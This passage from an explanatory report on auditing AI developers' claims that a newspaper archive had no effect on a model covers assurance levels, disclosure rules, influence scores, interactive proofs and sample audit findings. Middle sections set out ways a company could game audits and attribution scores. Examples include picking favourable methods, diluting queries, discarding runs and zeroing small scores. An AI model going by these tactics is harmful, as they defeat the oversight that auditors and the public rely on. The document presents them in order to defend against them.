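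An auditor without the skills to run attribution methods can use an outside expert. The auditor must then assess the expert's competence and objectivity and judge whether the work is adequate, which requires a sufficient understanding of the field. The IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on the use of external experts, including ISAE 3000, for assurance engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The auditor would need to look especially closely at an expert who developed the scoring method or who works for the company in another role.

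### AI Assurance Levels and access to training data

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of safety and security at the leading AI companies. Each level includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Access to training data and records | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements about training | A few weeks to a few months |
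| AAL-2, moderate | Subsets of the training data and samples of the logs | At least several months |
| AAL-3, high | The training data and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | Several years |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of the training data, backed by tamper-evident logs | Continuous |

The levels show what an auditor of the archive could do with each kind of access, although they weren't designed for claims about a single data source.

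At AAL-1, the auditor queries the model through an interface and relies mostly on the company's account of how it was trained. The auditor can't compute gradient-based influence scores, which require the model's parameters, or retrain the model without the archive. The auditor might be able to run a non-membership test such as PRISM on the company's older model, because access at this level includes the numbers from which the model calculates its probabilities.

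At AAL-2, the auditor sees only part of the training data, which makes it hard to rule out copies of the archive. If one in 10,000 training texts were a copy of an archive article, a random sample of 10,000 texts would have a 37% chance of containing none. If the company selected the sample, finding no copies would be even weaker evidence. Auditors at this level also repeat some of the company's internal evaluations, and they could repeat a few of its removal experiments too.

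At AAL-3, the auditor can search all the training data for copies and has full access to the model. With enough compute, the auditor could also calculate influence scores and retrain the model. A company very skilled at deception could still hide things, so at AAL-4 several independent teams inspect the company, and the auditors test its hardware and records for tampering.

Only the first two levels are realistic for now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the highest levels. Retraining large models could add far more.

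AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but an audit at that level may not meet ISAE 3000's requirements for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that engagements at this level wouldn't count as audits under some existing standards. Their sample conclusion is still a good model for cautious wording because it gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access before stating that the auditors "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability.

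### What disclosure rules and audit guidelines ask about training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following a template from the European Commission. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, explain that this requirement took effect in August 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce it until later in 2026. As of March 2026, they had found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers, and all passed except Microsoft's for its Phi model.

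A summary can help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, but not how much those articles affected the model.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) ask auditors to review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers, check whether the developer tracks consent, and verify that it assesses where its data came from. These checks could establish which archive files the company licensed and under what terms, but not what effect the files had on the model.

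The guidelines also refer auditors to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Brown describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification shows that the company has suitable policies and processes, but not how a particular model behaves, so a certified company could still make a false claim about the archive.

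A search found no mention of influence estimates in ISAE 3000's requirements for planning an audit and gathering evidence, in the descriptions of the four AI Assurance Levels, or in the Cloud Security Alliance's six audit and assurance controls. The search didn't cover the rest of the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the text of the AI Act, the Commission's template, or the ISO/IEC and NIST documents, so it remains unknown whether any of those accepts influence estimates as evidence that a data source had no effect. ISAE 3000 leaves the choice of procedures largely to the auditor's judgment, so an auditor who relied on influence estimates would have to justify using them.

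### How the audited company can shape the result

A company can influence the result of an audit without falsifying anything, because many reasonable-looking choices affect whether the archive appears to matter.

- The company could try several scoring methods and report the most favourable. If each of five methods had a 70% chance of flagging the archive and their errors were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one missed it.
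- It could dilute the effect with irrelevant queries. If the archive moved the answers to 40 political questions by 3 percentage points on average, adding 160 cooking questions that it didn't affect would lower the average to 0.6 points, which is within a one-point margin.
- It could redraw the boundaries of the source. Ten yearly files that each moved the answers by 0.3 points would all pass the test separately, although the whole archive moved them by 3. The company could also count only the files it licensed and leave out copies of the same articles from other websites.
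- It could score only part of the archive. If the whole effect came from 1,000 of the 100,000 articles, even a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of missing all of them. A company that knew which articles mattered could leave them out deliberately.

Direct removal tests have the same problem. A company could keep training pairs of models and stop as soon as the interval fitted inside the margin, which would raise the risk of a false pass above 5%. It could also discard inconvenient runs by calling them technical failures.

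Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own methods and criteria instead of checking the company's preferred ones. They also recommend preregistration, which means recording the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. For the archive, the record should include the exact files, the number of training runs and the rule for excluding failed runs. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor should document the company's objections.

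Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company refuses access without a good reason. For example, an auditor who wasn't allowed to search for other copies of the archive's articles should assume copies may exist. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who expects a restriction to make a conclusion impossible must normally turn down the engagement.

### Manipulating the scores

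People who supply training data can manipulate influence scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a system that pays suppliers when their examples rank among the most influential. A dishonest supplier could raise its scores by making small changes to its data. In experiments with images and text, this increased the supplier's payment to between 185% and 643% of its original level. The supplier didn't need to see the developer's training set or the scores.

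That system pays only for the top-ranked examples, partly because scores are less reliable for examples that contribute little. This unreliability is a bigger problem for claims of no effect, which depend on scores near zero.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness when several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. A single participant could inflate its measured contribution while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, the shares of most honest participants fell. An honest participant's low share might therefore reflect someone else's manipulation, and checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

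Both studies examine participants who want higher scores. Neither tests whether a developer could hide a source's influence. But a developer has much more control than a supplier, because it chooses the model, the training procedure and often the scoring method. An auditor would therefore be unwise to assume that hiding influence is harder than inflating it.

### Checking scores with an interactive proof

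A company could also report scores that it never properly calculated. An auditor may not have enough compute to repeat the work, so Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, propose an interactive proof, a procedure that lets a party with little compute check the results of a party with far more. The two sides agree on the training set, the model design and the behaviour. The check then has four steps:

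1. The auditor draws random subsets of the training data and gives each one a seed. The auditor secretly marks some of the subsets for checking.
2. The company trains a model on every subset and sends the auditor the models and its influence scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any of them doesn't match the company's version.
4. The auditor estimates how well the scores predict the models' behaviour, and how well the best possible scores would predict it. The auditor accepts the company's scores if the difference is small enough.

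The comparison in step 4 is between two average squared errors:

excess error = error of the company's scores − error of the best possible scores

Measuring only the first error wouldn't be enough. Suppose a company halves all its scores to pay its data suppliers half as much. An auditor might measure an error of 0.22 and find it acceptable without knowing that the original scores had an error of 0.022.

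Let ε be the largest excess error the auditor will accept. The number of models the auditor has to train grows in proportion to 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a cheating company, even with unlimited compute, would be very unlikely to get the auditor to accept scores with an excess error above ε.

However, the proof covers the average accuracy of the scores over random subsets, and a company could erase one source's influence with almost no loss of average accuracy. In the paper's notation, an example adds its score to the prediction if it is in the subset and subtracts it if not. Removing the example therefore lowers the prediction by twice its score. Suppose each of the archive's 100,000 articles has a score of 0.000001 for the probability of a certain answer. Removing the archive would lower the predicted probability by

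2 · 100,000 · 0.000001 = 0.2

or 20 percentage points. Now suppose the company reports a score of zero for all of these articles. If each example has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the excess error is the sum of the squared changes to the scores:

100,000 · 0.000001² = 0.0000001

An auditor who accepted an excess error of 0.01 wouldn't notice the change. Detecting it would require an ε below 0.0000001, which would make 1/ε² more than 100 trillion. A method with a high LDS can be wrong about a small source for the same reason.

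The auditor could treat each source as a single unit instead of scoring individual articles. The archive's score would then be 0.1, and replacing it with zero would add 0.01 to the error. Detecting that increase would still take on the order of 10,000 training runs, ignoring constant factors. For a claim about one source, the auditor could use far fewer runs by training ten models with the archive and ten without it.

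The proof also leaves other parts of the claim unchecked:

- It doesn't show that the company's product was trained on the agreed dataset. The auditor needs training records for that.
- It assumes a fixed seed, so it doesn't show that the scores would hold for other seeds.
- It compares the company's scores with the best possible scores that add up, and even those can misstate a removal effect. In the example of two newspapers that can replace each other, the best score for the archive implies a removal effect of 0.5, although removing the archive alone changes nothing.

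### Three draft findings

The newspaper company's auditor could write very different conclusions depending on the evidence. This one is unsupported:

> The archive had no effect on the model. Its total influence score was close to zero, and none of its articles ranked among the 500 most influential.

The draft specifies no behaviour or margin, so it claims that the archive had no effect on anything the model does. Positive and negative scores can cancel to give a total near zero, and the top 500 can miss articles that matter. More scores wouldn't fix this, because the claim also covers unmeasured behaviours and untested combinations of sources. The auditor should refuse to endorse the claim as it stands and ask the company to narrow it.

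A limited conclusion could be based on influence scores, provided the auditor has tested the method on data with a known effect:

> We scored the archive on 400 political questions we selected, using models trained with five seeds. The method did not flag the archive. In a separate test, it flagged all 20 planted sources, each of which moved answers by one to two percentage points, but it could still miss up to 14% of such sources. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that removing the archive would change the share of answers favouring the governing party by one point or more. We did not retrain the model without the archive or test whether other sources could replace it.

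To support this wording, the auditor has to set the rule for flagging sources before scoring, plant sources that resemble the archive, and confirm their effects by retraining. If the auditor tested the method on a smaller model than the company's product, the auditor should state this in the finding. Without any known-answer test, the auditor has no good basis for even this conclusion and should decline to give one.

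A well-supported finding requires retraining:

> In our opinion, removing the archive changes the share of answers favouring the governing party by less than one percentage point on the 400 listed questions, for models trained by the procedure described. We fixed the questions and the margin before training. In ten pairs of models with shared seeds, removal lowered the share by 0.2 points on average (90% interval: −0.38 to 0.78). In models trained without a second newspaper, adding the archive raised the share by 4.9 points, so this opinion does not mean that a model could learn nothing from the archive. We did not test other combinations of sources.

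Besides the 40 training runs, the auditor has to check the training records and repeat part of the training to confirm that the comparison models' training data did not include the archive or its copies. Without the test of the second newspaper, the opinion about removing the archive would still be valid, but readers would be more likely to misunderstand it.

Nobody can retrain a frontier model 40 times for one audit, so a finding that requires that many runs is realistic only for a fine-tuning file, data added late in training, or a small model. An auditor who bases an opinion on smaller models should name those models and shouldn't extend the opinion to the product.

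### What the report must disclose

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report describe its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. For a claim that a source had no effect, readers need at least the following:

- **Behaviours:** what the auditor measured, on which questions, and who chose them.
- **Margin:** the largest effect that would still count as "no effect", the reason for choosing it, and when the auditor fixed it.
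- **Seeds:** how many training runs there were, how much the results varied, and which runs the auditor excluded.
- **Miss rate:** how often the method missed planted sources, and how large their effects were.
- **Access:** which data, models and records the auditor could examine, and what the company refused to provide.
- **Untested combinations:** which other sources might supply the same content, including copies and reworded versions.

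The report should also identify the model version and the training set, because Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit conclusion lapse when the conditions behind it change, such as when the second newspaper is dropped from next year's training data.
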